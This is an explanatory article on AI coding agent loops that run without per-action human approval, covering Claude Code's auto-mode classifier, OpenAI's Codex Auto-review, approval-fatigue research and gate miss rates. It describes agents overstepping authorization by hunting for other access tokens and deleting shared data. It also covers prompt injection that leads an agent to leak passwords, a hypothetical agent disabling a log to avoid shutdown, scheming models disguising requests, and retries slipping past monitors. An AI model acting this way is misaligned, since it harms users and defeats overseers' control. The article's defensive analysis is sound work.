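# When AI agent loops can run without human review of each action, and what validation would justify it

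## How an agent loop works and where it can be checked

An AI agent loop is a program in which a language model chooses an action, has ordinary software carry it out, and uses the result to choose the next action. Programmers use such loops to repair code, update libraries and run experiments, and a run can last anywhere from a few seconds to a whole night. For most of these tools' short history, the main safeguard was per-action review, in which a person approves or refuses each action before it runs. A loop runs unattended when nobody has to approve its steps and nobody is watching them. It then needs other safeguards, which can be automatic checks on actions or finished work, limits on what the agent can reach, monitoring afterwards, or some combination of these.

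### The loop, step by step

The software developer Simon Willison defines an agent as "something that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal" (*Designing agentic loops*, 2025). Jie JW Wu, who studies coding agents, describes the steps in Michigan Tech's *AI Implementation for Reliable and Autonomous Experimenting Coding Agents*. He says the system takes a goal, proposes a change, executes it, reads the result, judges whether things improved and decides what to do next, repeatedly and with no human involved at each step.

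Suppose a developer types that a date-parsing test is failing and asks for a fix, which becomes the goal. A language model only produces text, so it cannot run the test itself. Instead, it writes a request, in a fixed format, to run a command. A surrounding program runs the command and adds the output (say, thirty lines of error message) to the model's input. The model infers from the error that the code mishandles leap years. It requests an edit to one file, then requests the test again. If the test passes, the model may judge the goal met and stop. Otherwise the cycle repeats, possibly hundreds of times.

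Two details of this mechanism matter for safety. The surrounding program can hold a request before running the command. Also, everything the agent reads, whether a test log or a stranger's web page, arrives as text in the same input as the user's instructions. Willison points out that an agent with a shell command can do anything its user could do by typing the same line.

An action is one step with an effect outside the model, such as a shell command, a file edit or a network request. A change is a finished piece of work that the agent proposes for adoption. In software, it is usually a pull request, which is a set of code edits proposed for merging into a shared repository. One change may take fifty actions to produce, and rejecting the change does not undo them. For example, if an agent deletes a production database table while preparing a bug fix, the table stays deleted even if a reviewer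 later rejects the fix.

A change can also be bad even when every action that produced it was harmless. Wu considers syntax errors and crashes the easy failures because they are obvious. He worries more about "code that runs perfectly and is silently wrong". Checks on individual commands are unlikely to find that kind of error.

### Four places for a check

Before an action, the surrounding program holds the agent's request until a person or an automatic check allows or blocks it. An automatic check at this point is called an action gate. It can use the exact command and whatever part of the conversation its designers pass to it, but not the action's outcome, which does not exist yet. In the "auto mode" of Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, the gate is a second language model, called the classifier, that decides in place of the user. According to Anthropic's *How we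 built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's requests but not the results of earlier actions. Many actions skip the classifier, including file reads and most edits inside the project directory. Anthropic relies on version control for those edits.

How long the loop waits depends almost entirely on whether a person or the classifier answers. A person might take a few seconds if they are at their desk, but the loop could be stopped until morning if they aren't. The classifier adds a round trip to a model, and Anthropic notes in its current documentation that most of this overhead comes from shell commands and network operations. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default. This figure comes from Anthropic itself and measures interruptions,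 not safety.

A sandbox is an enforced boundary around the files, processes and network an agent can reach. Actions can also be checked at this boundary, where the operating system compares a file path or network address with a list. The check doesn't take the command's purpose into account, so a plausible justification is unlikely to get a command through, but a secret sent to a permitted host will get through. The check adds very little delay to the loop, but people have to configure the sandbox beforehand. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance because each new capability needs setting up.

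Gates and sandboxes work independently and can be used together. In Claude Code, a sandboxed command has no network access by default. The agent names the hosts the command needs, the classifier reviews them together with the command, and an approval opens those hosts for that command only. A sandboxed command can still delete the working directory, and the agent can retry a command outside the sandbox unless the user turns on a strict setting.

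The next point for a check is just before someone adopts a change. A reviewer or an automatic change gate can see the full code diff and the test results, but little of what the agent did to other systems along the way. The loop can open a pull request and start the next task while the change waits for approval, which takes minutes if tests decide and hours if a person does.

A team can lose this checkpoint by accident, because adopting a change is an action the agent can take. By default, Claude Code's classifier blocks the merging of a pull request that no human has approved, but it allows the agent to push straight to the main branch of the repository it is working in, subject to rules about secrets and the like. (When auto mode came out, Anthropic listed pushing directly to main among the things to block.) A team that relies on reading every pull request therefore has to turn on branch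 protection at the hosting service, or edits can enter the main branch without a pull request.

Finally, a reviewer can check the whole record after the actions have run, including their results, and look for patterns across hundreds of actions that no single request would reveal. Anthropic describes an example in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data, and had a model grade each one twice, once for how severe the harm was and once for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. The loop doesn't have to wait for a check like this, but the check finds harm only after it has happened. The remaining options are to stop the loop, repair the damage and tighten the earlier checks.

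### Two loops that differ in who adopts the change

The self-driving technology company Nuro runs coding loops overnight. One of its engineers told Vorwerck that he started an agent at 10 p.m., that it ran until 5 a.m., and that three pull requests were waiting in the morning. These agents study cases that the evaluation suite has flagged as missed detections, draft a proposal, run experiments and keep iterating on a metric. Nobody approves the individual steps, though Nuro's engineers forbid the most dangerous commands, such as recursive deletes. A person still decides what to do with the three pull requests. This is a customer story published by the vendor, so it is good evidence that people work this way but not of how often it goes wrong.

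In one kind of loop, the agent edits its own code or instructions, runs a fixed set of test tasks, and keeps the edit if the score rises. Wu's GrowthHacker system is fairly close to this, but its agent edits code for off-policy evaluation (estimating from old records how a new decision rule would have performed) rather than its own code. It judges each edit in the same way, by running the code and comparing the new metric with a baseline, and uses the difference to guide the next attempt. Wu reports that one version succeeded in 98.1 to 100% of runs, meaning that the code executed and completed the task. He treats the quality of the outcome as a separate measurement, and adds that a feedback loop catches only the problems its verifier can detect.

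Both loops may run all night optimizing a score. The coding loop ends by proposing its edits, so a bad one waits in a queue. The self-improvement loop adopts its edits itself, with no human decision after someone chooses the test tasks and starts the loop. A bad edit then becomes part of the agent that writes the next one, and each further round of selection on the same score makes that score a less reliable guide to everything it doesn't measure.

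A second difficulty is that an agent's instructions and restrictions are often stored in neighbouring files. In auto mode, Claude Code sends edits to its own configuration directories to the classifier, even if the user has written a rule that would allow them. By default, the classifier also blocks Claude from launching another agent loop that has neither human approval nor a sandbox.

Yet part of the self-improvement loop already exists in this product. Claude can write "mods", plugins that change how Claude Code behaves. According to the Claude Code changelog (Anthropic, 2026), the mods Claude writes have turned on without user confirmation since 9 November 2026, both in auto mode and in the mode that bypasses checks. In those modes, the user no longer decides whether to switch on the agent's edits to its own software. This is not the full loop, because the changelog entry involves no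 bench score.

### Where the harm comes from

Anthropic names four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action.

- Overeager behaviour: the agent is trying to help and goes beyond what the user authorized. In a case adapted from Anthropic's incident log, an agent met a login error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other access tokens it could use.
- Honest mistake: the agent misjudges what an action will affect. It deletes a database that it takes for a test copy, and other teams were using it.
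- Prompt injection: somebody has planted instructions in content that the agent reads. A file tells the reader to post the project's stored passwords to a web address "for validation", and the agent does so.
- Misaligned model: the agent pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote, when auto mode was new, that it did not see this in practice, and it gave no case. A hypothetical one would be an agent that quietly disables a log because the log might lead someone to shut it down.

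Anthropic argues for the same defence against all four causes, which is to block the action. That is right for a single action, but the causes produce harm in different patterns, which matters when estimating how often harm will occur. Honest mistakes should be scattered across ordinary work. One poisoned web page can affect every loop that reads it on the same night, and a model with its own goal might behave well until it has an opportunity to pursue that goal.

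Overeager actions and honest mistakes tend to start with something the user didn't specify. Wu thinks a properly autonomous agent should notice an underspecified task and ask about it. Auto mode pushes somewhat in the other direction. According to Anthropic's documentation, it nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, except where the user's prompt or a skill (a packaged set of instructions) relies on them. This is understandable, because a clarifying question stops the loop until the user answers, just as an approval prompt does.

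### How the defaults moved

In 2025, coding agents asked for approval before acting. Willison wrote that September that Claude Code did so for almost every command. He found this tedious and, more importantly, thought it seriously slowed an agent whose strength is trying many things quickly. Each tool also had a setting that approved everything, which he nicknamed "YOLO mode". He advised using it inside a sandbox or on someone else's computer, but said most people took the risk of running it without either precaution.

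Claude Code never skipped all checks by default, but Anthropic said in its August 2026 announcement that 25% of interactive sessions started with checks bypassed.

Auto mode was meant to draw those users back. Anthropic released it as a research preview in the week of 23 March 2026, according to *Week 13 · March 23–27, 2026* (2026). In *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Anthropic offered it to the Team plan first and still recommended using it in isolated environments. Hall (2026) reported in *PSA* on 14 August that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans had begun to start in auto mode by default. The Anthropic changelog lists the same default for interactive sessions through outside cloud providers from 25 September, and for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan and provider from 28 September. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that most Claude apps would follow the next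 week on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

The current documentation makes an exception for unattended runs started by a script. These now begin in Manual mode unless the operator chooses another mode. In these runs, Claude Code refuses any action that needs approval and hasn't been approved in advance, so an operator who wants to use the classifier for a nightly loop has to turn it on. Anthropic also warns in the documentation that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and should not replace review on sensitive operations.

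### A nightly loop in numbers

In an invented example with round numbers for simplicity, a company runs a maintenance loop on its main repository every night from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. The agent updates libraries, repairs unreliable tests and removes dead code. In one night it proposes 20 changes and sends 1,000 actions to an action gate. Reads and ordinary edits inside the repository skip the gate, so they are not counted in the 1,000.

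The loop takes 50 gated actions for each change, or one every 29 seconds. A person who needed ten seconds to review each action would spend two hours and 47 minutes on them and have no time to sleep in between. An automated gate that took two seconds per action would add 33 minutes to the night. Reviewing the night's 20 changes at 15 minutes each would take a person five hours the next day. Over thirty nights, the loop produces 30,000 gated actions and 600 changes. If one in a thousand of each were bad, about one dangerous action would reach the gate each night, and there would be one bad change roughly every seven weeks.

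## What a person catches when approving each action

Reviewing each of the nightly loop's 1,000 gated actions for ten seconds takes a person almost three hours a night. The benefit depends on the person's miss rate, the share of dangerous actions they let through. When Anthropic made auto mode the default in August 2026, it published a measured miss rate of 86%.

### A planted command

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it never ran anything dangerous. Anthropic compared the testers' decisions with those of auto mode's action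 gate on the same commands.

The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%) and the gate blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that the gate alone blocked 800 commands and the tester alone blocked 6. That means both stopped 137 commands (143 minus 6), and the remaining 110 got past both.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
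| Gate allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Having a person review the commands that the gate allows would increase the share caught only slightly. The testers refused 6 of the 116 allowed commands, or about 5%, which would raise the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. With so few refusals, the 5% rate is uncertain (the 95% confidence interval is roughly 2% to 11%), but even a rate of 11% would bring the total only to about 90%.

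Whatever made a command hard for the gate seems to have made it harder for people as well, so multiplying the two miss rates would probably underestimate how often both miss. If the person and the gate failed independently, the testers would have refused 13.6% of the gate's misses too, or about 16 commands. They refused 6, and a shortfall that large is unlikely to be chance.

In the nightly loop, about one dangerous action a night reaches the gate. If the study's rates carried over, a person reviewing the actions the gate let through would catch a dangerous one about once every 175 nights. At ten seconds per action, that is nearly 490 hours of reading for each catch.

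When auto mode's gate blocks an action, Claude sometimes asks the user to approve it. The testers approved 800 of the 937 commands that the gate blocked, so a user who answered these prompts the same way would undo 85% of the blocks. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because a prompt that follows a block is rarer and more conspicuous than an ordinary one. But the study didn't include such prompts, so a team that relies on them should test them.

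### Typical review and careful review

Anthropic sells the product and used this result to justify changing its default, so the design deserves scrutiny. It has some strengths. Each tester faced one planted command, which gives 1,053 separate human decisions, and the testers didn't know about the test, so they couldn't prepare for it.

The weakest point is that the testers had nothing to lose. The code and machines weren't theirs, and someone who knows a study environment is disposable may reasonably approve a command they would refuse on their employer's database. Other features of the design have the opposite effect. People who know they are being evaluated tend to try harder, and a clearly dangerous command inserted into an unrelated task should be easier to spot than one that follows plausibly from the work. I expect the first effect to be larger, but nobody has measured either.

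Anthropic's announcement doesn't list the commands. If the researchers drew them from a short list, the gate's 116 misses could come from a few commands that it gets wrong every time, and a different list would give a different miss rate. The announcement also doesn't report how often the testers or the gate stopped something harmless in these sessions, which matters because a gate that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

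The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the gate's refusal rate stayed flat. Fatigue could explain the drop, but so could differences between testers. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the position of the planted prompt at random, and if it didn't, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts might be the ones who click fastest.

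In March, five months before the August study, Anthropic reported that the gate missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions, and wrote that for someone who approves every action carefully, switching to the gate is "arguably a regression". This is compatible with its August statement, because the August study measured how hired testers typically review, and nobody asked them to be careful. To match the gate, a careful person would have to catch 83% of the dangerous actions in the March set or 89% of those in the August set, about five times what the testers caught at their freshest. Anthropic did not publish a measurement of how many a careful person catches. There is some indirect evidence that attentive people catch dangerous actions, since Anthropic collected part of the March set from sessions in which an employee had refused them.

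Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is harder to interpret. Among the sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. "Serious" here means at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database. But users chose their own mode, and people who work on production systems, where an agent can do more damage, may well prefer manual approval. The rates among all sessions, rather than just flagged ones, could also be quite different. The result is consistent with the experiment but adds little evidence to it.

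### Approving 97 prompts in 100

Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's March figure and 97% according to its August figure. Many users may be clicking through by reflex, as Anthropic infers from the August figure, but the approval rate is poor evidence of that.

Suppose that one request in a thousand is dangerous, as in the nightly loop. A reviewer who refuses only the dangerous requests approves 99.9% of them all, and a reviewer who approves everything without looking approves 100%. That difference of 0.1 percentage points is far too small to detect among refusals made for other reasons. Real users refuse 3% of requests, so most of their refusals presumably have nothing to do with danger. They may have wanted a different library or changed their minds. The rise in approvals from 93% to 97% could mean that users pay less attention, or that the agent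 makes fewer annoying requests. To find out whether reviewers catch dangerous commands, somebody has to plant some among the requests and count how many the reviewers refuse.

The contrast with plans is more informative. When Claude presents a plan for approval before starting work, users reject 39% of them. The same product puts both questions to its users, and they answer one with an objection more than ten times as often as the other. They clearly do engage with plans. (It doesn't follow that they would notice a dangerous step in one, since rejecting a plan is often a matter of taste.)

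Changes to settings are better evidence of fatigue because users make them deliberately. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow-rule for shell commands, which approves every matching command in advance. About 5% of users allowed any shell command. Another 43% allowed any command that starts an interpreter such as Python or Node, which is nearly as permissive because a Python script can also delete files. The share of users with a shell rule was growing by about one percentage point a week. And 62% had either used the mode that bypasses checks or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command.

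The 13.6% catch rate overstates the protection from manual approval in one respect, because it covers only dangerous commands that produced a prompt. For a user with a Python allow-rule, many of the worst commands never produce one. Auto mode suspends these very broad rules while it is on, so the gate checks the commands, but the rules apply again as soon as the user switches back.

### Why attention runs out

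The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about operators in automated industrial plants. She observed that designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable at it, then have a person watch the machine for failures, which people do badly. Citing vigilance experiments, she argued that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens.

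Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the later research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). They found that complacency, or checking an automated system less than its error rate warrants, appears mainly when other tasks compete for people's attention. It affects both experts and beginners, and practice alone doesn't eliminate it.

A permission prompt meets these conditions almost perfectly. It interrupts the developer during other work, takes effort to read properly, and holds up the work if refused. Approving it is nearly always harmless, so the developer learns over hundreds of prompts that reading the command would have changed nothing. When a dangerous command appears in the same box as all the others, the developer approves it too. This can happen to a diligent developer, because paying less attention to a source that is nearly always right is sensible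 almost every time. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that approval fatigue appeared within weeks of Claude Code's launch.

The pressure to answer quickly also grows as people run more agents. Inc. Russia reports that in Anthropic's study of its own staff, agents spent 80% of session time waiting for a human reply, and by August they were working six times as many hours as the humans. The same article cites a Drexel University professor who says office workers become complacent because months of reliable output teach them that checking rarely changes the result, though they still take the blame when the system fails.

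Research on medical imaging suggests that hiring better reviewers may not help much. The Transmitter describes a study of 50 professional mammography readers who interpreted cases with and without an automated aid. The six most skilled found significantly fewer of the difficult cancers when they used the aid. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) covers an experiment in which radiologists received predictions from an AI tool that outperformed two-thirds of them. Their performance did not improve on average, partly because they often overrode the tool when it was confident. These tasks differ from approving shell commands, but both studies show that pairing a person with a good automatic judge doesn't reliably combine their strengths and can make the person perform worse.

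Bainbridge also noticed that people who only supervise gradually lose the skill that makes them useful as supervisors. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) gives this some support for coding. In its randomized trial of 52 developers, those who had AI assistance scored lower on comprehension, except when they used it to get explanations rather than to delegate the work. A reviewer who has delegated for a year may understand less of what the agent asks to do, even when they aren't tired.

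### Watching and interrupting

Experienced users are more likely to let an agent act without approving each action, but they also interrupt it more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared Claude Code users by how many sessions they had completed. Users with fewer than 50 sessions had all of Claude's actions approved automatically about 20% of the time, which rose to more than 40% by 750 sessions. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of Claude's turns (a turn is the stretch of work between Claude starting and stopping), while more experienced users interrupted about 9%.

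Anthropic takes this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong. That is plausible, but experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction regardless of who is watching. Anthropic acknowledges this possibility and adds that the product's default at the time pushed new users towards approving each step.

Why people interrupt matters more for safety than how often they do. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, which Claude itself sorted into categories, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Stopping a dangerous action was not among the top five reasons. Most interruptions keep the work on course, which may well prevent trouble later, but they don't replace a check before a destructive command. Deleting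 a directory can take less than a second, so by the time a person notices, they can only prevent the next action.

Anthropic's engineers are doubtful about relying on this, because the user has to be technical and attentive enough to notice the agent drifting. They add that longer and more ambitious shell commands make drift harder to see, and that the method suits teams of several agents even less. On Anthropic's public API, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex ones. Both figures are upper bounds, because the model used to classify the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

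Nobody is there to interrupt an unattended loop, but the agent can still stop to ask. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and it stopped itself more often than people stopped it. In 35% of these stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval before acting. These stops are useful, but they happen only when the agent has doubts, so an agent that mistakes a shared database for a test copy won't stop to ask about it.

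Anthropic concludes from the autonomy study that regulators should not require a human to approve every action, because this would create friction "without necessarily producing safety benefits". The company has an obvious commercial interest in that conclusion, but its August experiment, despite its limits, makes the conclusion harder to dismiss. A rule requiring approval can guarantee only that someone clicks to approve, which the testers in that experiment also did.

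### When the expert follows the agent

If people are bad at approving commands, perhaps they should leave the commands to a gate and keep the larger decisions. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes this division as the usual assumption about agents, with the agent doing the work and the expert still deciding what to measure and what to do next. The underlying paper tests that assumption in a randomized trial.

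Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (2026), asked 50 practitioners of causal inference (the branch of statistics that estimates what caused what) to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative, working with Claude Code. The analysts had to make four methodological decisions, such as whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar spent, and then recommend expanding the programme or ending it. Both options were defensible each time. A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each decision. The agent made the best honest case for that option, and the analysts did not know it had been assigned a side.

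On the four methodological decisions, the analysts went with the agent 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence. When they explained their choices afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's.

The direct effect on that recommendation was smaller and less certain. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that 54% of the analysts backed expansion when the agent favoured it, and 36% when it favoured the alternative. With 50 people, a difference of this size could be chance (p = 0.069). The agent may still have influenced the recommendation indirectly, because the methodological choices shape the estimate on which the recommendation rests. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten,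 ohne es zu merken* (2026) notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. I doubt this matters much for an effect as large as 86% against 50%, but it is a reason to be more cautious about the smaller effects.

Neither option was wrong, so none of these analysts made a mistake by following the agent, and the trial doesn't show that experts would approve a dangerous plan. It does show that an expert's sign-off on a decision is weak evidence that the expert made it, and that asking them afterwards won't settle whether they did. In *AI advice and expert judgment* (2026), the data scientist Stephen Turner worries about analyses that look sound but rest on choices their author barely considered. He suggests instructing the agent to state each such choice and the reasons an analyst might decide differently.

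Asking for a person's view before showing them the agent's may help them disagree with it. When analysts had already stated a preference and the agent argued for the other side, they switched in 60% of cases and held their ground in 40%, according to Mediafax. Across all the methodological decisions, only 14% ended up against the agent's lean. This isn't proof, since people who volunteer an opinion early may be more stubborn to begin with, but asking first takes little effort.

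### Decisions worth a person's time

Human approval is most useful when requests are few, a lot depends on each one, and the person can judge what the request means. Having few requests is not enough on its own. The testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in their sessions, before much fatigue could build up, so an operator who cuts 1,000 prompts to ten and changes nothing else should still expect most of the dangerous ones to be approved. Anthropic's sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%, which leaves more time for each remaining prompt but doesn't make it easier to understand.

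The wording of an approval request can help a person judge the action. Anthropic's engineers describe a shell command that finds every file with a certain ending and deletes it. They argue that an office worker using their desktop agent shouldn't have to judge such a command, and that a fixed boundary has to protect that user instead. A developer can read the command but can't tell from it how many files will match or who needs them. Either of them could refuse a request worded as "delete 4,112 files from the design team's shared folder, with no backup."

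Ordinary software should supply those facts by counting the files and looking up who owns them. If the agent writes the description and wrongly believes the folder is a scratch area, it will describe it as one. The person is also then judging the agent's case for the action, which the October trial suggests tends to go badly.

Timing matters for the same reason. At a quarter to ten, the operator of the nightly loop would still be awake and could decide whether the agent may delete branches that other people created, before the agent has found a reason to do so. At 3 a.m. the same question would be prompt number 600, and a failing test would stay unresolved until the operator answered.

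## Automatic approval of actions

An action gate replaces the person at the permission prompt. The most thoroughly tested one is in Claude Code's auto mode, and its published miss rates range from 5.7% to 81%. Interpreting these figures requires knowing which actions reach the gate, what information it gets, and what the testers counted as dangerous.

### One deletion, step by step

In a case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked Claude Code to "clean up old branches" (a branch is a parallel line of work on the same code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected some by a name pattern and issued a command to delete them.

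In auto mode, Claude Code would first compare that command with the user's rules. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, a matching deny rule blocks a command in every mode, while a matching allow rule usually lets it run at once. In Git, deleting a branch on a server is a form of push, so a user who had allowed every command beginning with "git push" would have unknowingly approved this deletion, and the classifier would never receive the command. Anthropic warns in its configuration guide that even narrow rules can let a destructive argument through, and offers a setting that suspends all shell allow rules while auto mode is on.

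Reads and edits inside the working directory normally skip the classifier. The deletion is neither a read nor an edit, so it goes to the classifier unless a rule matches it.

The classifier works in two stages. First, the model answers yes or no in a single token, without reasoning, and is instructed to err towards blocking. Most actions pass this stage. If an action is flagged, the model gets the same input again, but with a different final instruction to reason carefully before deciding. Anthropic expects the branch deletion to fail this second check because the request was vague, the deletion is irreversible, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

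### What the classifier doesn't receive

The classifier's input contains the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code leaves out the agent's explanations and the results of its tool calls.

It removes the explanations because an agent trying to finish a task can produce persuasive reasons for a bad action, such as a claim that the user implicitly approved it earlier. It removes the results because an attacker's text arrives through them. In the earlier example of a planted file containing a request for the project's passwords, the classifier doesn't receive the file, only a request to send passwords to an outside address, which the user never asked for in any message.

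When Anthropic included the explanations and results in the classifier's input, the classifier did worse on real overeager actions, possibly because a longer transcript is harder to read and gives the agent's framing more influence. When Anthropic left out the user's messages as well as the explanations and results, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly requested.

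This design often leaves the classifier unable to determine where a name came from. If the agent asks to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the agent may have found it in a list or made it up. Anthropic has since restored some of the missing information. Before a command that could discard uncommitted work, Claude Code runs a status check itself and passes the result to the classifier. Before a push, it checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted. Ordinary software collects this information, so the agent can't distort it.

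The main agent still reads every tool result, so an attacker can redirect it even if the classifier never receives the attacker's text. A separate probe therefore scans results for planted instructions and adds a warning before the agent reads them. Delegation creates another risk because the first agent's instruction replaces the user's message, making everything the second agent does look authorized. The classifier checks the task when the first agent hands it over and the second agent's work when that agent reports back.

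### After a block

When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the refusal as if it were the command's output, with a reason and an instruction to find a safer approach rather than a way around the block. A false block therefore usually leads to only one retry. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

An unattended run has no user to ask. When Anthropic described auto mode in March 2026, Claude Code ended the process at that point. The current documentation describes a different behaviour for scripted runs with no way to prompt anyone: the blocked action doesn't run, but Claude keeps working. (If the classifier returns no usable verdict, Claude Code also refuses the action.)

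This makes long runs more robust, because a few false blocks no longer end them. It also removes a limit that Anthropic had called a backstop against an agent that repeatedly pushes towards something the user wouldn't want. Suppose an agent tries five variants of a dangerous action and the gate has an independent 17% chance of missing each one. The chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.83⁵, or about 61%. Real attempts would resemble each other, so the true figure is probably lower, but it should still rise with every variant. Claude Code can pass each refusal to an operator's script, which could count refusals and end the run.

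### Trading misses for false blocks

Anthropic tested the two stages in March on three sets of actions. The first contained 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees. The second contained 52 real overeager actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards. The third contained 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out, many of them disguised.

| | False blocks, real traffic | Misses, real overeager actions | Misses, synthetic data theft |
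|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only release actions that the first has flagged, so adding it can lower the false-block rate but can't lower the miss rate. It released about 95% of the harmless actions in its queue and about 11% of the dangerous overeager ones. With 52 actions, 17% means about nine misses, which is a small basis for a rate. (The 6.6% would be 3.4 actions, so Anthropic presumably averaged several runs.)

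In the nightly loop, the gate receives 1,000 actions a night, about one of which is dangerous. The first stage alone would block about 85 harmless actions and reach the limit of 20 before midnight. With both stages, the gate would block about four harmless actions. Over thirty nights, adding the second stage would prevent about 2,400 false blocks, but about five dangerous actions would get through instead of two. That is a good trade if the agent can damage only a disposable copy of the repository, but it may be a terrible one if the agent can reach the production database.

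### Danger and consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger, such as a force-push that would overwrite a branch's history on the server, but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. The user had written "Clean up the PR", which doesn't mention force-pushing, or had approved a similar action once before. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version that helped more than it hurt.

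This is difficult because the second stage exists to release harmless actions that look dangerous, and one of the best reasons to release such an action is that the user asked for it. A model that looks for consent will sometimes infer it from a sentence that doesn't quite give it.

The current rules leave less room for this error. For most dangerous actions, the user can lift a block only by naming the action and the specific thing that makes it dangerous. For example, "force-push this branch" authorizes a force-push, but "clean up the repo" doesn't. A few rules apply even when the user consents, including the one against sending private data out. A user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

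In an unattended loop, nearly all the consent comes from instructions that someone wrote before the loop started. The classifier can assess a deletion much more easily if the operator has named the branches the agent may delete than if the operator has asked for a tidy repository. The classifier also enforces prohibitions such as "don't push", but it rereads them from the conversation at every check, and Claude Code may lose them if it condenses older parts of the conversation during a long run. A deny rule is a safer way to prohibit an action because Claude Code stores it outside the conversation.

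### Review at the sandbox boundary

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, that handles far fewer actions. Codex works inside a sandbox, where it can edit files in a chosen directory and run local commands without network access. A second agent, called Auto-review, judges only requests to act outside those limits.

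In an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. With manual approval, all 720 requests would have interrupted someone.

Three stops in 10,000 actions is very few for a developer at a desk, but stops matter more when a loop runs overnight. At the same rate per request, a loop that sent 1,000 requests to this reviewer would stop about four times, and each stop could last until morning.

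Auto-review approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved. OpenAI sensibly treats this as a measure of usability, because agreeing with users is weak evidence of safety when users approve nearly everything. For safety, Trębacz and colleagues measured recall, the share of dangerous cases that the reviewer denies.

| Test | Recall | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic overeager actions | 90.3% | 9.7% |
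| Synthetic prompt injection | 99.3% | 0.7% |
| MonitoringBench (hard version) | 96.1% | 3.9% |

The prompt-injection score covers only remote code execution, theft of secrets and uploads to outside hosts. When the researchers added destructive deletions and data tampering, recall fell to 90.2%, although they say most of the additional misses were not serious. On MonitoringBench, they counted a run as caught if the reviewer would have denied any action in it, even if the denial came after the harm.

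The 9.7% for overeager actions is hard to compare with auto mode's 17% because OpenAI wrote its cases, while Anthropic collected its cases from real sessions, and synthetic cases tend to be clearer. Auto mode also did about three times better on synthetic cases of data theft than on real overeager actions, though the different type of harm may explain part of that.

OpenAI also made the opposite choice about the reviewer's input. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer normally gets the agent's visible messages and tool outputs, but not its hidden reasoning, and it can run read-only checks. It could look up whether "job abc123" exists and who owns it. However, the agent or text planted by an attacker can also sway the reviewer. OpenAI's red-teamers (people and programs that attack a system to find its weaknesses) found ways to mislead it into approving commands.

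OpenAI's Codex aborts the current turn after three denials in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews. In a scripted Claude Code run, by contrast, the agent continues despite repeated denials.

Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review does not guarantee security or defend against scheming, in which a model strategically hides its intentions. A scheming model could write a request that looks harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer does not check actions. Auto mode reviews more kinds of action, but a sufficiently careful model could make those look harmless too.

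### Attacks from outside researchers

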